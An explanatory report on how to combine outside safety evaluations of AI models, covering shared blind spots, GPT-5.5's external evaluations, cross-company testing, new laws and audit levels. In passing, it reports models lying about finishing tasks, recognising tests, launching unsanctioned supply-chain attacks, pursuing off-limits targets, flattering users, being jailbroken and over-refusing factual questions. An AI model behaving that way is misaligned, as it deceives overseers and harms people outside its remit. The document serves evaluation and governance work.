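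Readers shouldn't rank developers by the length of their lists of known weaknesses. *The Agent Incident Registry* doesn't support such rankings because public reports don't show how much people used each system. A developer that invites many testers and publishes everything they find will also have a longer list than one that keeps its reports private.

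## Weighing several evaluations of one model together

Suppose five outside evaluations of Alder's next model find no serious weakness. If all five evaluators made the same mistake, their results together may be little better evidence of the model's safety than one result alone.

### Why clean results don't simply add up

Imagine 200 models, half of which have a serious weakness. An evaluator misses the weakness in 40% of the weak models and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones, so 40 weak models and 95 sound ones get a clean result. If Alder's model is one of these 135, the probability that it has a serious weakness has fallen from 50% to 40 ÷ 135, or about 30%.

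A second evaluator, working independently, would clear 16 of those 40 weak models and about 90 of the 95 sound ones, which lowers the probability to about 15%. But if the second evaluator repeats the first one's method exactly, the same 135 models pass again and the probability stays at about 30%. (In practice a model's answers vary, so even an exact repeat adds a little.)

Most evaluators fall somewhere in between. Suppose 20 of the 100 weak models fail only in Indonesian, and every evaluator tests only in English. Each evaluator still misses 40 weak models, but they all miss those same 20.

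| Clean results | Independent evaluators | Evaluators with the shared blind spot | Exact repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 15% | 22% | 30% |
| 5 | 1% | 21% | 30% |

Because of the blind spot, the last three evaluations are almost worthless, however carefully the evaluators did them. One test in Indonesian would be more useful than all three.

Evaluators can share other things besides language. If they use the same test set and its answers have leaked, all their scores will be too high. If they use the same automated grader, it will misjudge the same kinds of answer each time. Testers with the same training will tend to miss the same attacks.

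A shared harness can cause the same problem. OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, because users are likely to rely on it. This is a sensible minimum, but if Codex handles some tasks badly, every evaluator who stops at the baseline will underestimate the model. The sealed test environments that followed the 2026 incidents could also make several evaluators' scores too low at once.

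Evaluators of one model may also depend on the same developer for payment and permission to publish. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result. Its terms in November 2025 also let it review and approve what they published. METR, which takes no payment, still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Being paid by the same developer may make evaluators all cautious about how they describe a jailbreak, though it doesn't make them miss the same one. If a developer can block reports, readers need to know how many evaluations it commissioned as well as how many were published.

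### Repeating a test, changing the method or changing the claim

Suppose a second evaluator, Cedar, wants to add to Birch's work on Alder's cyber safeguards. It could replicate the test by sending the same 40 requests through the same harness and using the same grader. This would show whether Birch made a mistake or got an unusual result by chance, but it wouldn't reveal a flaw in the method, because Cedar would be using the same method.

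Cedar could instead test the same claim by a different method, which researchers call triangulation. It might give inexperienced people two weekends to get working attack code from the model. If they also fail, Alder's claim becomes more credible, because anything that might have misled Birch's experts probably wouldn't affect a study of novices in the same way.

Cedar could instead test whether the model helps with biological weapons. Alder needs that breadth, but a clean result on biology is hardly any evidence about break-ins. A system card that lists eight evaluations of eight different risks has one piece of outside evidence for each risk.

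### The outside evaluations of GPT-5.5

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published on 23 April 2026, summarises enough outside evaluations to try this on a real model. Every row of the table comes from that card, so OpenAI chose what to report in each one and may have left out limits that the evaluators stated.

| Evaluator | Claim tested | Access | Method | Result | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
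| SecureBio | What the model knows and will share about dangerous biology | Two pre-release checkpoints for eight days, biology filters off | Knowledge tests, agent tasks, conversations | Beat all expert scores on the knowledge tests; refused detailed practical help | Many refusals on one agent test; no systematic jailbreaking; released version slightly different |
| US CAISI (biology) | Whether it could help biology experts in national security scenarios | Representative launch checkpoint and a version that refuses less | Hypothetical scenarios | No broad increase over a helpful-only GPT-5 | None |
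| US CAISI (cyber) | Whether its cyber skills exceed earlier models' | Representative launch checkpoint and a version that refuses less | Hacking puzzles, a benchmark, probing by experts | Beat earlier GPT models on the tests; experts saw a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex | None |
| Irregular | How well it can attack | Not stated | Single-skill challenges and 11 long tasks | Solved 7 long tasks (GPT-5.4: 5), with average success of 26% (GPT-5.4: 9%) | Lacks some skills that real attacks need, such as operational security |
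| UK AISI (capability) | How well it can attack | Representative launch checkpoint and a version that refuses less | Short tasks and simulated networks | Solved 90.5% of expert tasks within five tries (GPT-5.4: 71.4%); completed a 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts | No active defenders; scores still rising at the token limit |
| UK AISI (safeguards) | Whether cyber safeguards stop experts | Safeguards that OpenAI later changed | Expert red-teaming | Universal jailbreak | Could not verify the final safeguards |
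| Unnamed outside red-teamers | Whether cyber safeguards stop experts | Several versions of the safeguards | Red-teaming, including long agent tasks | Final version blocked all their verified high-severity jailbreaks | None |
| Apollo Research | Whether it deceives, sandbags or can sabotage | Representative final checkpoint and an earlier one | Simulated tasks | No sandbagging; lied about finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples (GPT-5.4: 7%) | Often recognised tests |

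The cyber capability rows support one another best. CAISI, Irregular and AISI used different tasks, and all three found that GPT-5.5 was better at attacks than earlier models. AISI's result alone would be weak evidence, because its margins of error (12.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 19.8 for GPT-5.4) overlap, but chance is much less likely to explain three results in the same direction.

They agree less on how big the improvement was. CAISI's experts called it marginal, while AISI saw GPT-5.5 complete an attack that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had not. But one success in ten attempts is weak evidence of a difference, because an older model with the same 10% chance of success would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time.

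OpenAI's own testing also gives some support to Apollo's finding about the coding task. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding work with GPT-5.5, the model seemed slightly more misaligned than its predecessor in most categories, though not severely. Apollo invented its tasks and OpenAI used real ones, so this is triangulation, even if the two tests didn't measure exactly the same behaviour.

The two biology results can both be right if GPT-5 already knew a great deal. SecureBio compared the model with people and with other leading models and found knowledge beyond that of experts, while CAISI found no broad increase over GPT-5. SecureBio's agent test also suffered from refusals, which CAISI could avoid with its second version. CAISI's scores would help, but the card doesn't give them.

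SecureBio also found that the model reliably refused to give practical help, but expert red-teamers in a separate biology campaign got harmful answers from it. These results are consistent, because SecureBio mostly just asked the model for help, while the red-teamers kept trying to jailbreak it. OpenAI says a filter caught the serious jailbreaks. The card doesn't include whether those red-teamers came from outside the company.

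Several important risks have no row. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5 could speed up AI research only with its own evaluations, and the introduction to that part of the card rules out the "High" level for GPT-5.4, the previous model. The card also lists no outside test of chemical weapons, of conversations with users in a mental health crisis, or of GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same model with more computing per answer. The lack of a GPT-5.5 Pro test matters because scores in AISI's tests were still rising at the token limit. In thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz calls the card stingy compared with Anthropic's.

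### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Outside testing became broader over the next two releases. The card for GPT-5.6 adds sections on two kinds of AISI test that GPT-5.5's card lacks, one of alignment and one of how well monitors can follow the model. For Astra, OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan on prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that an agent reads), which GPT-5.5's card covered only with internal tests. One of the most worrying outside results came on 28 September, 25 days after Astra's system card, when AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Testing also became more cautious, as AISI tightened its security and OpenAI promised to work with institutes, evaluators and rival developers on safer practices for high-risk tests.

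### When evaluations disagree

If one evaluator finds a weakness and another doesn't, the probability of a serious weakness is about 83%, given the error rates from the example. With those rates, 24 of the 100 weak models would fail the first evaluation and pass the second, compared with about five of the 100 sound ones. If somebody has reproduced the failure, the clean result is useful mainly as evidence that the weakness takes some effort to find.

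Before concluding that either evaluator made a mistake, a reader should check whether they tested the same thing.

**Version.** AISI's jailbreak and the unnamed red-teamers' reassuring result don't contradict each other, because OpenAI changed the safeguards between the two tests. Published scores can change as well. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that one score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's launch post fell from 87.8% to 78% in under three hours and later rose to 83%. OpenAI also corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after launch because of a misconfigured test.

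**Safeguards.** A model can fail a test with its filters off and pass with them on without any contradiction.

GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios on OpenAI's cyber ranges but completed AISI's 32-step attack in only one of ten attempts. These results are closer than they look because OpenAI ran each scenario 16 times and counted it as passed if the model succeeded at least once. By that rule, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass a scenario about 81% of the time.

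**Grader.** Two graders may disagree about the same answer, particularly when a model steers the user towards something harmless instead of refusing.

These checks sometimes leave a disagreement unresolved. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did, which seems hard to reconcile with AISI's finding about supply-chain attacks. Astra may have learned to leave one kind of target alone without learning to respect limits in general, or it may have recognised OpenAI's test. The simplest way to find out would be for OpenAI and AISI to run each other's tests on the same checkpoint.

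### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of its filters for the other, and they exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. An automated auditor held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with each model, plus 250 longer ones, and Claude Opus 4 scored them. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, and every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter or agree with users too much.

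OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, they refused up to 70% of questions, which avoided many false answers but made them less useful.

Both companies warned against treating these results as exact comparisons. Each knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a text-only harness designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts. Human red-teamers had found the prompts for OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions by attacking OpenAI's models, so Claude may have had weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

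The graders caused problems too. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. One request was for ways a landlord could turn away families and disabled people without admitting it. The grader passed Sonnet 4 for refusing outright but failed Opus 4 for listing lawful criteria that apply equally to all applicants. Anthropic, for its part, used Claude to judge Claude models. Bowman and colleagues hid the models' names from the judge, but it could still have favoured a familiar style.

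The most useful check was Anthropic's second auditor, which chose its own lines of attack and ran 50 times on each model. It again found OpenAI's models somewhat more willing to help with misuse overall, but o3 no longer did better than the Claude 4 models. So o3's advantage on misuse depended on the method. The weakness of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is better established, because OpenAI also found them easier to jailbreak than its reasoning models, using different prompts and a different grader, and had no commercial reason to exaggerate this.

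### Reaching an overall judgement

A reader with several reports on one model could work through them in this order:

1. Write down one claim about one version of the model and its safeguards. Set aside evaluations of other claims, and mark those of other versions.
2. List what the remaining evaluations share, including the harness, test set, grader, kind of tester, funding and control over publication. Count near-copies as one evaluation.
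3. Start with confirmed failures. Unless an outsider has retested the fix on the released version, treat the weakness as open, however many clean results there are.
4. Where results conflict, compare versions, safeguards, budgets and graders. If the conflict remains, report it instead of averaging the scores.
5. For each clean result, estimate how often that evaluator would miss a serious weakness that the earlier ones had also missed. The overlap between two teams' findings gives a rough starting point. Repeat the calculation with a more pessimistic figure, and if the decision changes, commission a test by a different method.
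6. List the risks that no outsider tested, and don't let good results elsewhere stand in for them.
7. State the judgement with a rough probability and the result that would change it most.

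## Laws, audits and scorecards that set requirements

Until recently, a developer like Alder could decide for itself whether to commission third-party evaluations. Several new rules limit that choice, though most of them only require Alder to describe its outside testing, not to arrange any.

### What each rule requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose large-scale risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. The Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring the kind of work Birch does. Signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it.

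The chapter has two exemptions. One is for a model at least as safe as another that has already been through a full assessment. The other is for a developer that searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. That developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it would give Alder little reason to search hard.

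After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. Similarly safe models are again exempt. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who test and publish responsibly. The Code doesn't give a figure for "adequate". Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. Alder could probably comply by writing that no outsider had tested the model. But if it breaks a promise in its own framework, it can face a fine of up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't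 clear what counts as a violation. Alder therefore risks a fine for skipping an outside test only if it promised one, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises.

New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

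Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US law to require large developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits, according to Latham & Watkins. Neither California's SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires them (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

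Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. The published frameworks must address third-party evaluations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but a compliance audit doesn't have to include any new attack on the model. If Alder commits in its framework to a red-team exercise before each release, an auditor could confirm from the records that it took place. Alder would still need somebody like Birch to do the exercise, and it could pass the audit by following a weak framework exactly.

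The law also concerns very large harms. In an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Birch's first job for Alder was about novices breaking into small firms, and the harm from such break-ins would normally fall far below those thresholds.

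The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The table also includes two California laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed on 9 September 2026.

| Rule | What it requires of outside testing | When it applies | What it leaves open |
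|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Independent evaluators test the model before release and have access to it afterwards, with exemptions | Published July 2025; EU enforcement powers over the underlying duties began in August 2026 | How many evaluators are enough, and how hard a developer must search |
| California SB 53 | Developers describe how they use third parties and disclose how far evaluators were involved | Since 1 January 2026 | Whether any outside test takes place |
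| New York RAISE Act | Similar disclosure, with no annual audit | From 1 January 2027 | Whether any outside test takes place |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits of compliance | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Whether auditors attack the model themselves |
| California SB 813 | The state sets criteria for designating expert verification organisations | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Whether any developer hires one |
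| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law must register and meet independence rules | From 1 January 2029 | Whether the public sees their reports |
| White House Accord | Signatories have an external auditor | Signed 29 September 2026 | What happens if a company doesn't keep to it |

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues think outside scrutiny should cover a developer's whole organisation. They worry most about what they call an abstraction error, which means examining one part of a company correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion about the rest.

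Birch could make this mistake with Alder in several ways. It might test the flagship model while Alder runs a version with fewer filters for one large customer. It might test the right product a week before Alder loosens a filter. The model might refuse a harmful request in a chat but complete it when an agent splits the job into small steps. Or the filters might work while the model's weights sit on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without filters.

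An auditor would therefore also look at computing hardware and governance. Records of how Alder uses its chips might reveal a large, unannounced training run, and interviews might reveal that staff routinely skip a mandatory check.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and harms that develop as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues found that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out the last kind and that the EU Code covers it partly. A developer could therefore comply with both US laws without examining whether its chatbot makes users emotionally dependent.

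They also reviewed the state of outside assessments in December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. Contracts were confidential and different each time, and system cards sometimes didn't name the evaluators. Each assessment covered a single point in time, although companies often changed their products afterwards, and few assessments examined how a company makes safety decisions. Some of this has since changed, notably with the embedded evaluators of 2026, but taking part is still mostly voluntary.

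### Four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. These are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe only what an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time | What the auditor does | Estimated cost | What could still escape |
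|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests several versions of one system and reads some internal documents, but mostly trusts what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff, and checks that the tested model is the one in use | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training runs |
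| AAL-3, high | Several years | Can examine any system or decision, and monitors the company continuously | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams use tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might add that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Only an AAL-4 audit would be reliable even if the company was determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need that level to verify an agreement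 between the US and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-1 already exists, and they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. AAL-4 isn't feasible yet.

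At every level, an audit's conclusions should lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. This is a problem for the annual audits in Illinois. If Alder changes its filters every month, its configuration could change a dozen times before the next audit. Continuous monitoring would help, but the proposal includes very little of it below AAL-3.

Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, which could gain from more auditing. That is a reason to be careful with their estimates of cost and readiness, but it doesn't affect their point about abstraction errors.

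### Accreditation, and who pays the auditor

Most readers of an audit can't repeat it because the evidence is confidential, so they have to trust the auditor. An accreditation body could check for them whether the auditor is competent and independent. This check matters more once a law makes audits compulsory, because a developer that doesn't want an audit has a reason to hire the least thorough auditor.

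Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialities. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. It would be modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies.

Accreditation would help more against incompetent auditors than against auditors who want to please their clients. Enron's auditor was a large licensed firm. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed after accounting fraud, as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI have very few potential clients. If every client paid the same fee, an auditor with five clients would lose 20% of its income when an upset client left, while an accountant with a thousand would lose 0.1%.

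The proposal includes standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

California's new laws don't go that far. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a designated verification organisation can accept payment from the developer at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the organisation may still hope for another contract. Developers don't have to hire such an organisation, but they may want to. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the standards is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case.

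CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules for the registry. Auditors have to pay a fee and describe their methods and standards, but they don't have to pass an examination. They can't audit systems they helped design. People who work on an audit can't negotiate for a job with the developer until the day after the audit ends. An earlier draft would have made auditors wait 12 months.

The most useful part of AB 1405 may be its requirement that auditors list in their report anything within the scope that they didn't assess, along with any important gaps in their evidence or access. If Birch never received the released version, it would have to include that. But the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the developer, so the public might never read about the gap. AB 1405 also covers only audits of controls that state law requires, which probably excludes voluntary red-teaming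 like Birch's.

Accreditation could also do harm if it tied testers to today's methods or kept out small teams with new ideas. An accreditation body could reduce this risk by setting strict rules on conflicts of interest and security while letting testers choose their attacks.

### The developers' position

In its 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum accepts outside assessment, where appropriate, as a complement to internal work, and describes three purposes for it. For confirmation, an outsider repeats the developer's tests or reviews its reasoning. For robustness, the outsider uses its own methods, which can include attacking the safeguards. For supplementation, the outsider lends the developer expertise or staff, such as a biologist who helps design an internal test.

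A system card should make clear which of these took place. If Alder hires a biologist to help design its own test, the test improves, but no outsider has challenged Alder's conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum also writes that open-ended assessment can involve a developer's own staff if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. These staff could be very good at finding flaws, but they would still work for the company whose release they might delay.

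The developers are right that repeating a full set of tests is expensive, outside methods vary in quality, and few people know both AI and a field such as biosecurity well. The Forum wants accreditation and common methods to develop further. It disagrees with Brundage and colleagues mainly about who should decide when an outside assessment is appropriate. The Forum would leave that to developers, who would choose the timing and depth according to the model's risk. From 2028, the Illinois law will remove part of that choice by requiring an annual audit.

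### What scorecards measure

Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion. This ceiling can be higher than any company's actual score. For example, if Alder scores 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and a rival scores 0% and 80%, each averages 40%, but their peer ceiling is 80%. The 54% figure suggests that companies could improve a lot by adopting one another's commitments.

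Two of the areas where companies scored lowest affect red-teaming. Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, the criterion that includes open-ended red-teaming. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The frameworks also often used phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken a promise.

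These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect actual practice and that they graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Alder could score well by promising an outside red-team exercise before every release, even if it never ran one, while a rival that invited ten evaluators to attack its model could score badly because its framework was vague.

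The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, is broader. The edition that Stelling and colleagues describe has 33 indicators in six areas. It grades what companies do as well as what they promise, and one indicator covers whether outsiders test models before release. The December 2025 edition gave no company an overall grade above C+. Because the overall grade combines many indicators, a reader interested in outside testing would need to check that indicator separately.

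A promise in a framework is still useful because readers can check whether it was kept. If Alder promises an outside red-team exercise before each release, a reader can look in the system card for the evaluator's name, the dates and the version tested. If these are missing, the reader can compare the promise with the account of third-party involvement that SB 53 requires from large developers.
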